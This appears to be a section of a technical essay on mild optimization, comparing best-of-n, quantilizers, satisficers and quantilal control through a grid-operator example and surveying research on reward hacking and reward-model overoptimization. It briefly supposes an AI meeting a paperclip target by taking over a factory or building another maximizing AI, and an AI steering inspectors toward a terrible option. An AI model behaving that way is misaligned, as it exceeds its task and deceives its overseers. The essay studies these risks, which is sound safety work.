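The table compares best-of-100 with the 1% quantilizer in the grid, using the savings from the earlier quantilizer example. An option's rank is the share of the base distribution that it outscores.

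| | Best of 100 | 1% quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio bound | 100 | 100 |
| Average rank | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| KL divergence from the base distribution | 3.6 nats | 4.6 nats |
| Average saving | £519,000 | £561,000 |
| Risk if the ten harmful plans are the top ten | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Risk if they rank just inside the top 1% | 0.37% | 1.0% |
| Risk if they rank just outside the top 2% | 0.14% | 0% |

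The quantilizer always picks from the top 1%, while the best of 100 draws falls outside it 37% of the time. The quantilizer therefore has the higher average score, but best-of-n spreads its risk more smoothly over the ranks.

The average rank of best-of-n is n/(n + 1), because a fresh draw has a 1 in n + 1 chance of beating the best of n others. The usual formula for its KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. For a quantilizer, the average rank is 1 − q/2 and the KL formula is log(1/q). Beirami and colleagues showed that the best-of-n KL formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper limit. If a model has two equally likely answers, the true divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 3.6 nats at n = 100 and keeps growing with n. In the grid, with 100,000 equally likely plans, the formula is too high by at most 0.2 nats.

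No rule has a higher expected score than the quantilizer for a given ratio bound, while best-of-n has nearly the highest possible average rank for a given KL divergence. The policy that maximizes average rank under a KL limit multiplies each base probability by a factor proportional to e^(λu), where u is the option's rank and λ sets the strength of the selection. Best-of-n multiplies it by n × u^(n−1), which has almost the same shape near the top, where nearly all the winners are. A quantilizer limited to 3.6 nats draws from the top 2.7% and has an average rank of 98.7%, compared with 99.0% for best-of-100, which has the same KL divergence.

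Beirami and colleagues value a low KL divergence because it suggests that a model keeps its other abilities. That is a good reason to prefer best-of-n for a chatbot, but a low KL divergence doesn't limit rare harms the way a ratio bound does.

The main practical advantage of best-of-n is that it takes only 100 verified draws. Picking one of the best two out of 200 takes twice as many and raises the average saving to only £538,000. An operator who already knew the score at the 99th percentile could draw until a plan reached it, which takes 100 draws on average and gives exactly the quantilizer's distribution.

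### What the guarantee needs in practice

As with a quantilizer built from samples, the draws should be independent, and the generator must not see earlier scores. The limit of n × p(x) still holds for correlated draws if each one on its own follows the base distribution, but they give the operator less to choose from.

The score must also not have been used to train the generator. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes best-of-n as using the reward model to rerank answers rather than as a training objective. It warns that choosing the top answer under a flawed reward model can still make results worse. Training the generator on the same score can also raise r. In the earlier example, r rose from 0.01% to 0.2%, which raises the limit for best-of-100 from 1% to 20%.

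Training on the winners has the same effect. Beirami and colleagues note that the developers of the language model Llama 2 fine-tuned it on best-of-n outputs. If a generator learns to reproduce the winners of best-of-100 exactly, and an operator then runs best-of-100 on the new generator, some plans could be 10,000 times as likely as they were under the original generator, and the limit on the risk in the grid would be 100%. The operator needs to review plans from the new generator and use the r measured on those plans.

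The cap on n has to cover every draw whose score could have influenced the choice. An operator who runs best-of-100 five times and keeps the best result has run best-of-500, with a limit of 5%. Plans that the verifier rejects don't count, because the base distribution here is restricted to the verified set.

The cap itself depends on r and on the cost of the harm. With the earlier figures, where harmful plans do £20 million of damage, the guaranteed value of best-of-n is

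£100,000 × (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n) − n × £2,000

This is highest at n = 50, at about £350,000, compared with £391,000 for the 2% quantilizer. If only 1,000 clean reviews support the limit on r, the £2,000 becomes £60,000 and the best n is 1, a plain random draw.

### What happens to quality as n grows

The ratio bound limits rare harms, but a flawed score can also lower the ordinary quality of the selected draws. Most experiments on best-of-n measure this loss of quality.

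Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the basic experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its scores "gold". They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices between pairs of answers. They then used the smaller models' scores to select answers and measured the gold scores of those answers.

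As n grew, the gold score rose and then fell. The gain was close to d × (α − β × d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β depend on the reward model, so it peaked at d = α/(2β). This formula, chosen using data up to n = 1,000, still made accurate predictions when tested up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. Larger reward models and more training data gave higher gold scores.

Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar effect, and concluded that KL is a poor way to compare how hard different methods optimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar rise and fall when developers train directly on preferences without a reward model.

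Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that, as n grows, average true quality either keeps moving in one direction or turns exactly once. At a turning point,

∫ v(u) × (1 + n log u) × u^(n−1) du = 0

where v(u) is the true quality of an option with rank u, and the integral runs from 0 to 1. Raising n slightly makes options ranked above e^(−1/n) more likely and all others less likely. For n = 100, that is roughly the top 1%. A larger n therefore helps as long as the options in that top slice are better than the ones they displace.

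Their algorithm, HedgeTune, solves this equation for n, using a sample of options that have both the ordinary score and a trusted one. They tested it with 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts, and it found the n at which true quality peaked whenever quality rose and then fell as n grew. In another test, they made the score misleading only for the top 5% of 60,000 answers. From about n = 50, the answers chosen by a tuned, milder version of best-of-n had about 10% higher true quality than those chosen by the standard version.

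HedgeTune requires the trusted score only once, which is practical when the concern is ordinary quality. It is much less useful for rare harms, because a calibration sample of 1,000 grid plans would usually contain none of the dangerous ones, and the algorithm would then recommend an n based on savings alone.

More preference data allows a larger n, but true quality improves slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the 2022 design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and n up to 8,192. They increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score for each M. That score grew roughly in line with √(log M), so squaring the amount of data adds only about 40% to the gain when M is large. The fit was very close with clean labels and slightly looser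 when noise had flipped a third of them, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well in some settings.

Under their theory, the KL budget should grow with log M, where M is the number of comparisons. The KL divergence of best-of-n is about log n − 1, so if all the comparisons are relevant to the task, the useful n lies between about √M and M, up to constant factors. For 10,000 comparisons, that range is roughly 100 to 10,000, which is too wide to set a cap without testing. The theory also assumes that true quality follows a bell curve, so it doesn't account for a plan that is a disaster 1 time in 10,000.

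Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain why quality can turn down, using problems whose answers are either right or wrong. Best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose the scores of right answers follow a bell curve with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and those of wrong answers one with a lower mean μ₂ and a larger standard deviation σ₂. When n is small, the difference in means favors right answers. When n is large, the wider spread of the wrong answers produces the highest scores. The two are roughly level at

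n* = exp((μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2(σ₂ − σ₁)²))

If the means for right and wrong answers are 1 and 0 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.4, n* is about 23. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.2 instead, n* is about 270,000. A small error in measuring the spread can therefore make a cap on n far too high.

To see which case is common, they scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model, using six reward models. Right answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers often had a larger spread. They also propose a stopping rule that needs no labels. It fits two bell curves to the scores so far, treats the curve with the higher mean as the right answers, and stops once the number of draws reaches the estimated n*. With the most affected reward model, this improved accuracy on the problems where standard best-of-n got worse. But ten harmful plans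 among 100,000 are far too few for the fit to pick out as a second curve, so the rule can't replace a limit based on r.

### Softer versions

Soft best-of-n draws n options and picks one at random, giving each a probability proportional to e^(λ × score). With λ = 0, it is a random draw, and as λ grows, it approaches standard best-of-n. Khalaf and colleagues found that a well-chosen λ reaches the peak in true quality without the later decline. When favoring higher scores always lowered true quality, the best λ was 0.

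Softening also lowers the ratio bound, but a quantilizer with the same bound has a higher average rank. With n = 100, λ = 3 and each option's rank as its score, softening makes the top option about 3.1 times as likely as in a random draw, and the average rank is about 72%. The matching quantilizer draws from the top 32% and has an average rank of 84%.

Khalaf and colleagues also propose Best-of-Poisson, which sets n for each decision to one plus a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ. It comes within 0.007 nats of the best possible trade-off between average rank and KL divergence. Its ratio bound is μ + 1, the average number of draws.

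Results outside language are less encouraging. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies models that turn camera images and instructions into robot actions. As n grew, the rule increasingly selected actions whose predicted scores were too optimistic. With n = 75, the team tried four strengths of soft selection on 60 cases, ten times each. No strength was best at both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations for every type of scoring error. The team calls soft selection a modest remedy.

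Other variants change the score. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism, the reinforcement learning principle of lowering the scores of options whose value is uncertain. On a set of school maths problems, the accuracy of standard best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while the pessimistic version kept improving.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, come closest to the ratio bound. They prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal if rules are judged by how often their answer beats an ordinary draw. Because a large n can still do damage, they add a penalty based on the total probability that a rule gives options in excess of M times their base probability, and prove that performance then no longer declines as n grows. Any rule with a ratio bound of M or less has a penalty of zero, so this is a soft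 form of the same limit. But a win rate counts a slightly worse plan and a catastrophic one as the same loss, so the result offers little reassurance about rare, enormous harms.

### Score errors with heavy tails

Heavy-tailed score errors can defeat a limit on KL divergence, and a small example modelled on the proof in *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows how badly.

Suppose all options are equally good, and the score overstates an option by more than x points with probability 1/x³, for x above 1. The average overstatement is 1.5 points. Now let a policy, with probability 10/T, choose an option overstated by more than T points, and otherwise draw as usual.

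| Threshold T | Chance of choosing above T | Gain in average score | KL divergence | Largest ratio to the base distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | about 15 points | 1.06 nats | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 1% | about 15 points | 0.15 nats | 10 million |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | about 15 points | 0.020 nats | 1 billion |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | about 15 points | 0.0024 nats | 100 billion |

The policy gains the same 15 false points in every row, while its KL divergence shrinks toward zero. Someone who monitored only the average score and the KL divergence would see a large improvement from a tiny change in behaviour, and would miss the problem that the ratios in the last column show.

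A ratio bound does much better here. At most, a rule with t = 100 can draw only from the most overstated 1% of options, which gains about 5.5 points, while best-of-100 gains about 4.8. Gaining 15 points requires a ratio bound of about 1,300.

But a ratio bound doesn't make strong selection useful. *Catastrophic Goodhart* also considers a rule that, like a quantilizer, draws at random from the options above a score threshold. If the errors are independent of true value and have much heavier tails than true value does, the average true value of the chosen options falls back to that of a random draw from all the options as the threshold rises. The next table keeps the same errors, but true value follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

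| Share of options in the pool | Average true value | Average true value with a perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 1% | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| 0.1% | 0.3 | 3.4 |
| 1 in a million | 0.03 | 4.9 |

Cutting the pool from 10% to 1% multiplies the limit on hidden harm by ten and nearly halves the real benefit. An operator who saw only the scores would think the smaller pool was better.

It is unclear how often this happens. *Catastrophic Goodhart* examined two open reward models and found that the scores of 16,000 answers written by a language model looked approximately normal, which suggests light-tailed errors. It also describes a search for strings of text with unusually high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would have required about 13 nats and raised the average score by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and the paper warns that future rewards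 could have heavy tails, as financial returns do.

If errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, stronger selection should keep improving quality, but Gao and colleagues saw quality fall. *Catastrophic Goodhart* suggests that the errors in real reward models depend on true value. Suppose a score is exact for very good and very bad options but noisy for mediocre ones. The highest scores then go to mediocre options with large positive errors, and strong selection picks those.

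The team suggests capping or rescaling the score to remove its heavy tail. Rescaling alone doesn't change which plan best-of-n picks, because it uses only the order of the scores, but a cap can change the pick by creating ties. If the operator caps the score at a level that 5% of plans reach and breaks ties at random, no plan becomes more than 20 times as likely as in a random draw, however large n is. In the grid, this keeps the risk of hidden harm to at most 0.2% and saves about £400,000 on average when n is large.

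## Making many decisions in a row

The risk limits described so far apply to a single choice, but the grid operator chooses a plan every week, so the risk builds up over the year.

### A year of weekly plans

A random draw from the verified set does hidden harm 0.01% of the time. Over 52 weeks, the chance of at least one harmful plan is 1 − 0.9999^52, or about 0.5%. If the operator uses the 1% quantilizer, the chance of harm is at most 1% each week and at most 1 − 0.99^52, or about 41%, over the year. The 41% limit assumes the weekly limit holds whatever happened in earlier weeks. If it holds only on average, the weekly limits add up, and the yearly limit is 52%.

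Suppose the operator will accept a 1% chance of any hidden harm in a year. The 52 weekly limits, each t × r, must then sum to at most 1%, so t can be at most 0.01/(52 × 0.0001), or about 1.9, and q must be at least about 0.52. With the savings from the earlier quantilizer example, drawing from the top 52% saves about £165,000 a week on average, compared with £100,000 for a random draw and £561,000 for the 1% quantilizer.

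With best-of-n, each draw adds at most 0.01% to the risk, so a yearly risk budget of 1% allows 100 draws. The operator needs 52 of them to have one plan a week, which leaves 48 extra. Using one extra draw in each of 48 weeks raises the year's savings by about £2.4 million, compared with about £350,000 for using all 48 in a single week, because each further draw in the same week adds less than the one before.

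Even random draws use up the full 1% budget after 100 weeks. Selecting harder for longer requires showing that r is smaller. Using the 1% quantilizer for one year within that budget requires an r below about 2 in a million. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 1.6 million clean reviews, which at ten minutes per review would take one person about 150 years.

If the operator puts a price on harm instead of setting a budget for it, the number of weeks doesn't affect which q has the highest guaranteed value, because savings and hidden costs both grow in proportion to the number of weeks. In the earlier example, where a harmful plan does £20 million of damage, the best q is 2% for one week or for a thousand. But over a year, the 2% quantilizer has up to a 23% chance of choosing at least one harmful plan. Pricing harm therefore makes sense when money can repair the damage, but a budget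 is better for harm that should almost never happen.

### Harm that takes several steps

The limits so far apply when each harmful plan does its damage in its own week. Some harms come only from a combination of plans, and the limits for those are much weaker.

Suppose one in ten of the verified plans available each week postpones maintenance on a transformer. Postponing it once or twice is harmless, but the transformer fails after six postponements in a row. With random draws, the chance that any given six weeks are all postponements is 0.1^6, or one in a million. Postponing maintenance saves money, so suppose those plans are exactly the top 10% by savings. A 10% quantilizer then postpones maintenance every week, and the transformer is certain to fail.

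The quantilizer made each postponement ten times as likely, so the sequence of six became one million times as likely. In general, a rule with a ratio bound of t at each of N steps can make a particular sequence up to t^N times as likely. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* gave the same warning about stock trading, that if a quantilizer chooses separately each day, correlations between the days "can multiply into something worse".

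The operator gets no warning from reviewing single weeks, because no single plan is harmful and r is zero. The operator has to review whole sequences drawn at random, and the number of reviews needed grows with the factor. To keep the risk of a harmful six-week sequence below 1% when the factor is one million, the operator would need to review about 300 million sequences and find no harm in any of them.

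### Choosing once for the whole year

The operator could instead treat a full year of plans as one option and draw once from the top fraction of years ranked by total savings. The ratio bound then applies to the whole year, so no combination of plans becomes more than 1/q times as likely.

The table compares the two approaches, assuming the base distribution draws each week's plan independently, so that the weekly savings are independent too.

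| Rule | Limit on the yearly chance of a plan that is harmful by itself | Largest factor for any particular year | Average yearly savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw every week | 0.5% | 1 | £5.2 million |
| Top 52% every week | 1.0% | about 6 × 10^14 | £8.6 million |
| Top 52% of whole years | 1.0% | 1.9 | £5.8 million |
| Top 91.5% every week | 0.6% | 100 | £5.7 million |
| Top 1% of whole years | 52% | 100 | £7.3 million |
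| Top 1% every week | 41% | 10^104 | £29.1 million |

If each harmful plan causes damage by itself, choosing every week is much better than choosing a whole year's plans at once. Both top-52% rules limit the yearly chance of harm to 1%, but choosing weekly saves £2.8 million more. Good and bad weeks mostly cancel out over a year, so even the best 1% of randomly drawn years are only about 40% better than average.

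If harm can come from any combination of plans, choosing whole years is better than choosing weekly. An operator who chooses weekly, and is equally selective every week, can keep the largest factor at 100 by drawing from the top 91.5% each time. The operator could instead draw from the top 10% in two weeks of the year and at random in the other 50, since the two factors of 10 multiply to 100. With these savings, both weekly methods average £5.7 million a year, which is £1.6 million less than drawing from the top 1% of years.

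Choosing for a whole year at once is often impractical, since nobody knows next winter's weather. The options would have to be policies that respond to the weather, and the operator would have to score them in simulation, which adds the simulator's errors to those already in the score.

### Best-of-n for tokens, answers and tasks

Best-of-n makes any option at most n times as likely, so what this guarantees depends on what counts as an option. Suppose a language model carries out a task by writing ten answers of 200 tokens each, and the operator uses best-of-4.

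| What the operator chooses between | Choices per task | Largest factor for a complete task |
|---|---|---|
| Next tokens | 2,000 | 4^2,000, or about 10^1204 |
| Answers | 10 | 4^10, or about 1 million |
| Complete tasks | 1 | 4 |

Choosing between tokens gives almost no protection, because a single token is rarely harmful and nearly every harm in a text comes from a combination of tokens. If each token can become up to 4 times as likely as it was under the original model, a 200-token answer can become up to 4^200 times as likely. The real increase will usually be far smaller, but the ratio bound no longer rules out a large one.

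Choosing between answers limits the risk from any one answer to four times what it was. This is enough if the harm would come from a single answer, such as a dangerous set of instructions. It isn't enough for an agent that could do harm through ten innocent-looking steps, such as copying a password in one answer and using it in another. For such an agent, the operator should choose between complete attempts at the task.

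Choosing between complete tasks has two drawbacks. The score has fewer chances to improve the result, as with whole years on the grid, and the candidates must have no effect until the operator has chosen one. An agent can write four versions of a program in a sandbox and keep the best, but it can't do that with emails it has already sent.

### Independent games

The MIRI announcement of Taylor's paper says that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. The table of yearly plans suggests why, since quantilizing over whole sequences wastes most of the possible improvement and quantilizing at each step lets the factors multiply.

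Taylor studied a case in which quantilizing at each step is safe. The steps are independent games, and the total score and total hidden cost are sums over the games. The single-decision theorem then applies to each game, so the total hidden cost of quantilizing every game is at most 1/q times that of drawing at random in every game. The factors of 1/q don't multiply across games because the hidden cost of each game doesn't depend on what happened in the others.

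The games are rarely independent. A grid plan that empties the batteries changes what is possible the following week. Suppose operators almost never start a week with empty batteries, and half of the verified plans are harmful when a week starts that way. The r measured under the operators' plans is then very low, but a rule that picks plans for their savings may empty the batteries often, exposing the grid to the much higher risk week after week. A limit on each weekly choice does not account for this, because the danger comes from how often the grid starts a week with empty batteries.

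### Quantilal control

Vanessa Kosoy extended quantilization to systems whose choices affect their later situation. The setting is a finite Markov decision process, a standard model with a finite number of states and actions. The current state and the system's action determine the probabilities of the next state, and each state s has a score R(s).

Let z(s) be the share of time that a policy spends in state s, with each step counting for less than the one before by a constant factor. Let z₀(s) be the same share under a base policy, such as the human operators' usual practice. Each state also has an unknown penalty P(s), which represents hidden harm. The penalty is never negative and averages at most k under the base policy, but nothing else is known about it.

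The problem is then a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The system picks a policy, and an imaginary opponent picks the penalty that hurts it most, within the limit k. By the same reasoning as for the ratio bound, the average penalty is at most

k × max(z(s)/z₀(s))

The opponent can reach this limit by putting the whole penalty on the state with the largest ratio. The value that a policy guarantees is therefore

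Σ R(s) z(s) − k × max(z(s)/z₀(s))

This has the same form as G(q) − k/q for a single choice, with 1/q replaced by the largest ratio of state visits. A quantilal policy is one with the highest guaranteed value. For a single choice this is an ordinary quantilizer, but here it doesn't usually amount to drawing from a top fraction of the states, because the process limits how a policy can divide its time among them.

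Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, shows how to find one by linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a sum under constraints that are also sums. The unknowns are the guaranteed value V and, for each state s and action a, the share of time φ(s, a) that the system spends in s taking a. The program finds the largest V that meets these constraints:

- No share is negative, and all the shares add up to 1.
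- The shares fit the process, so the time spent in each state matches the flow into it from the starting point and from other states.
- The system spends no time in any state that the base policy never visits.
- For every other state s, V is at most the average score minus k × z(s)/z₀(s).

The last constraint needs only one inequality per state, because the opponent can always inflict the largest possible penalty by penalizing a single state. The policy then takes action a in state s with probability φ(s, a) divided by the total time spent in s. Solving the program takes time polynomial in its size, and if the inputs are exact fractions, the resulting probabilities are too.

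### A three-state example

Suppose a grid operator can run three kinds of week. A steady week saves £100,000. An export week, in which the operator sells stored power abroad, saves £300,000. A flex week, in which it pauses heat pumps at peak times, saves £250,000. After an export or flex week, the next week has to be steady, so that batteries can recharge and homes can warm up.

After a steady week, the human operators choose another steady week 80% of the time, export 10% and flex 10%. Over a long run, five-sixths of their weeks are steady, and export and flex weeks make up one-twelfth each. Suppose hidden harm costs at most £10,000 a week on average under this policy, but nobody knows which kind of week causes it. To keep the arithmetic simple, all weeks count equally.

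| What the system does after a steady week | Average weekly saving | Largest ratio of state visits | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the operators | £129,000 | 1 | £119,000 |
| Always stays steady | £100,000 | 1.2 | £88,000 |
| Always exports | £200,000 | 6 | £140,000 |
| Always flexes | £175,000 | 6 | £115,000 |
| Flips a coin between export and flex | £187,500 | 3 | £157,500 |

Always exporting saves the most, but it makes half of all weeks export weeks, six times the operators' share. If exports cause all the hidden harm, that harm then costs £60,000 a week instead of £10,000. The coin flip makes a quarter of all weeks export weeks and a quarter flex weeks, so the harm costs at most £30,000 a week, whichever kind of week causes it.

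No policy guarantees more than the coin flip. Suppose the opponent puts the whole penalty on export weeks with probability 71% and on flex weeks with probability 29%. Each harmful week then costs £120,000, so export and flex weeks are each worth about £215,000 on average. A steady week is worth £100,000, and at least half the weeks must be steady, so no policy can average more than about £157,500.

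The best policy depends on k. If the operators' hidden cost is below about £4,200 a week, always exporting has the best guarantee. If it is above about £29,200, the system should copy the operators. Between those values, the coin flip is best.

A system that looks only at the current state needs the coin, because a fixed choice after each steady week would lead to all exports or all flexes. In ordinary Markov decision processes, by contrast, some fixed policy that looks only at the current state is always optimal. A system with a memory could alternate export and flex weeks and get the same long-run shares without randomness, but only because there are many weeks to divide up. If the system chooses once, a fixed choice puts everything on one option, which the opponent penalizes.

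The example also shows why counting state visits gives a better limit than counting choices. The coin flip makes an export five times as likely after each steady week (50% instead of 10%). But the system has fewer steady weeks than the operators do, so it has only three times as many export weeks.

### What the method assumes

The guarantee holds only if the operator knows the process. If the model underestimates how often an export leaves the batteries empty, the real shares of time and the ratios will differ from the calculated ones. The operator also has to know how often the base policy visits each state, which is hard for rare states. A state that occurs once in 10,000 weeks will probably not appear in a 19-year record, and the program would then never enter it.

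The penalties also have to add up state by state. In the example, each flex week does the same harm regardless of what came before. Postponed maintenance breaks this assumption because its harm depends on the previous five weeks. The operator can fix that by including the number of consecutive postponements in the state, but somebody first has to realize that maintenance history matters. Under random draws, that number is six or more in about one week in a million, so a policy with a largest ratio of 100 would have six or more in at most one week in 10,000.

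The safest choice is to include the whole history in the state. The limit then covers every possible sequence, as it does when the operator chooses a year at a time, and the savings fall in the same way. Including the history also greatly increases the number of states. Even without history, 100 batteries with ten charge levels each have 10^100 combinations, far too many for a linear program that lists every state.

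Useful extensions would let a system learn the process as it runs, avoid states it can't leave, and handle continuous or partly hidden states. Learning is the hardest to make safe, because the system would have to try actions before it knew their consequences. LessWrong's list of posts on quantilization runs to June 2025, but no title after Kosoy's two posts in April 2018 mentions Markov decision processes. Reactive control improvisation is an alternative where the specification allows it, because it limits the probability of whole sequences.

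## Accepting the first option that is good enough

Quantilizers and best-of-n compare a batch of plans before choosing. An operator can instead set a target, such as saving £461,000 in the week, draw verified plans one at a time, and run the first that reaches it. The risk of this satisficer depends on the target, the length of the search and the order in which it draws the plans.

### A quantilizer whose q nobody chose

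Let a be the probability that one draw from the verified set reaches the target, and p(x), as before, the probability that it gives plan x. The satisficer accepts x on the kth draw if the first k − 1 draws all fall short and the kth is x. If x reaches the target, adding up over all k gives

chance of running x = p(x) × (1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + ...) = p(x)/a

Plans that fall short have probability zero. These probabilities are the same as those of a quantilizer with q = a, so the ratio bound is 1/a. The search also takes 1/a draws on average.

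The table shows several targets in the grid example, using the same savings as before.

| Target | Share of verified plans that reach it | Average number of draws | Average saving | Limit on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £100,000 | 37% | 2.7 | £200,000 | 0.03% |
| £300,000 | 5% | 20 | £400,000 | 0.2% |
| £461,000 | 1% | 100 | £561,000 | 1% |
| £700,000 | 0.09% | 1,100 | £800,000 | 11% |
| £921,000 | 0.01% | 10,000 | £1,021,000 | 100% |

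The operator sets a savings target, which determines q, but the rule works even if nobody calculates q. The value of q can also change while the target stays the same. Suppose power is cheap one week and every plan saves half as much as usual, so only the top ten plans in 100,000 reach £461,000. If those are the ten harmful plans, the satisficer is certain to run one of them.

An auditor would see the problem in a log of the draws. If the draws are independent and a rule decides when to stop by looking only at the plans drawn so far, the average number of draws is a valid ratio bound. Plan x comes up p(x) times per draw on average, and the rule can't run x more often than x comes up. The auditor can therefore estimate this bound by counting draws, without knowing the scores.

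### A cap on the number of draws

If the operator gives up after N draws, we can treat all N as made in advance. As with best-of-n, the satisficer can run a plan only if it is among them, so the ratio bound is N. The proof doesn't depend on the target, so the bound holds even if the target is far too high or only harmful plans can reach it.

With a cap of N = 20 draws, the risk is at most 0.2%. If 1% of plans reach the target, the search succeeds with probability 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. In the cheap-power week, the capped search finds one of the ten harmful plans 0.2% of the time. An uncapped search takes about 10,000 draws to find one and then runs it.

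Capping the search at 20 draws lowers the overall risk only because the operator runs no new plan in 82% of weeks. In an ordinary week, up to 1% of the plans that reach £461,000 are harmful, and a plan found within 20 draws is as likely to be harmful as one found later.

For the search to find an acceptable plan 95% of the time, the cap must be about 3/a draws, or 300 when a is 1%. With that cap, an operator who doesn't know the value of a can guarantee only that the risk is at most 300 × r, or 3%. A cap that is both safe and useful exists only if harmful plans are much rarer than acceptable ones.

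### When no plan reaches the target

An operator who has drawn 20 plans without success has several choices. The table assumes that the existing human-made plan saves nothing, and it leaves out that plan's risk.

| After 20 failures, the operator | Average saving | Limit on the risk if 1% of plans reach the target | Limit if nobody knows the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the existing plan | £102,000 | 0.18% | 0.2% |
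| Runs the best of the 20 | £359,000 | 0.18% | 0.2% |
| Draws 20 more, then runs the existing plan | £186,000 | 0.33% | 0.4% |
| Keeps drawing until a plan reaches the target | £561,000 | 1% | None |

Running the best of the 20 is a good choice here, unless a plan below the target is unacceptable for some reason other than money. It saves far more than the existing plan, and the same limit applies because the rule still chooses among 20 draws.

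If none of the 20 plans meets the target and the operator lowers it a pound at a time until one passes, the operator also ends up with the best of the 20. Doing this with the whole verified set selects the plan with the highest savings, which makes the satisficer a maximizer. If the operator instead draws new plans after lowering the target, those draws count toward the cap.

Raising the target after a success is more dangerous because it feels like ordinary ambition. Suppose each week's plan has to beat the last one, starting from a random draw. The target then rises by £100,000 a week on average, and by the tenth week it averages £900,000. Only about one plan in 8,100 reaches that level, so that week's risk could be as high as about 81%. With a cap of 20 draws, the risk stays at or below 0.2% every week, but the operator fails more often to find a plan that meets the target.

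### How high to aim

A high target can also select plans that only look good. Suppose people choose among possible futures by inspecting a description of each one. Some terrible futures would look wonderful under inspection, even if nobody designed them to. An unlimited search for the most impressive description would tend to find one of these, because there is no reason to expect a good future to be the one that impresses inspectors most.

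If one future in a million passes as acceptable, and one in a billion passes but is terrible, a satisficer searching at random picks a terrible future 0.1% of the time. If the standard rises until only terrible futures pass, the satisficer picks a terrible one every time. Up to some point, a higher standard usually means a better future, but past that point it excludes the good ones. Nobody knows in advance where that point is, which is a good reason to set the target no higher than the job requires.

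The one-in-a-billion figure is calculated for candidates drawn at random, so it doesn't apply to candidates from an AI that is trying to get a terrible one accepted.

### The order of the search

The proofs above need fresh random draws. If the operator instead checks plans in a fixed order, the satisficer always runs the first one that reaches the target. Its ratio bound is 100,000, the same as the maximizer's, and neither a low target nor a cap on the number of plans checked improves it. If the order runs from the highest savings to the lowest, the satisficer runs the plan with the highest savings, as a maximizer would.

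In automated planning, the branch of AI that finds sequences of actions to reach a goal, programs called "satisficing" search in an order that is far from random. The International Planning Competition has optimal tracks, where a planner must find the lowest-cost plan, and satisficing tracks, where any plan that reaches the goal counts and lower-cost plans earn more points. Planners in the satisficing tracks usually use heuristics to estimate how far each partial plan is from the goal, and work first on those that seem closest.

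A heuristic planner on the grid would probably try the change with the largest forecast saving first. Suppose switching off heat pumps saves £500,000 and no other single change saves more than £100,000. The planner reaches the £461,000 target in one step and, if the verifier passes the plan, runs it every time. With the same target, a satisficer drawing at random would run a harmful plan at most 1% of the time.

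Anytime planners return a first plan quickly and then look for better ones until someone stops them. Each new plan has to beat the last, so the target keeps rising, and many of these planners will find the best plan if they run for long enough. A time limit is a poor substitute for a cap on draws because, even with random draws, a computer that is ten times as fast makes ten times as many draws in an hour, which raises the ratio bound tenfold.

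Searching through programs from shortest to longest has a similar problem. Suppose the only programs that reach the target are one harmful program of 20 bits and 100,000 careful programs of 30 bits each. A search by length always picks the harmful program. If the base distribution picks each bit at random, the careful programs together are about 98 times as likely as the harmful one, so a satisficer drawing at random picks the harmful program about 1% of the time.

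Shuffling the list once and reusing the order is only a partial fix. The chance that the first acceptable plan is harmful is again at most 1%, but if it is harmful, the operator runs it every week.

### What "good enough" leaves open

The order matters so much because a target separates acceptable options from unacceptable ones but doesn't determine which acceptable one to take. For example, an AI that only has to make one paperclip, and has a button that makes one, could meet its target by pressing the button. It could also meet the target by taking over the factory, or building a second AI that maximizes something else, before pressing the button.

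A maximizer is dangerous but fairly easy to analyze, because anyone can work out properties of the best option from the problem. A satisficer's choice depends on details of its search, so two satisficers with the same score and target can behave very differently. The rule does not make a satisficer do the least it can to reach its target, though people often imagine that it will. An operator who wants small side effects has to include that requirement in the specification or the score.

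A target can have a sensible basis, such as weighing the effort of another draw against its expected gain, and still leave the choice among acceptable plans undefined. Random order fixes this by giving each acceptable plan x a definite probability, p(x)/a. These probabilities depend on the base distribution, so an auditor should ask for the distribution and the cap as well as the target.

### Learning which options are good enough

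The grid operator has a forecast for each plan before running it, but most recent research on satisficing concerns learners that find out how good an option is only by trying it. The standard model is the multi-armed bandit, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of K options with unknown average rewards. Regret is usually the total reward lost compared with always picking the best option. Satisficing regret counts only the shortfall below a target.

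Feng, Ma and Zhu (2024), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits*, give a method called SELECT that works in rounds:

1. An ordinary learning algorithm runs for a while, and SELECT picks one option at random from those it tried.
2. SELECT tests that option a fixed number of times.
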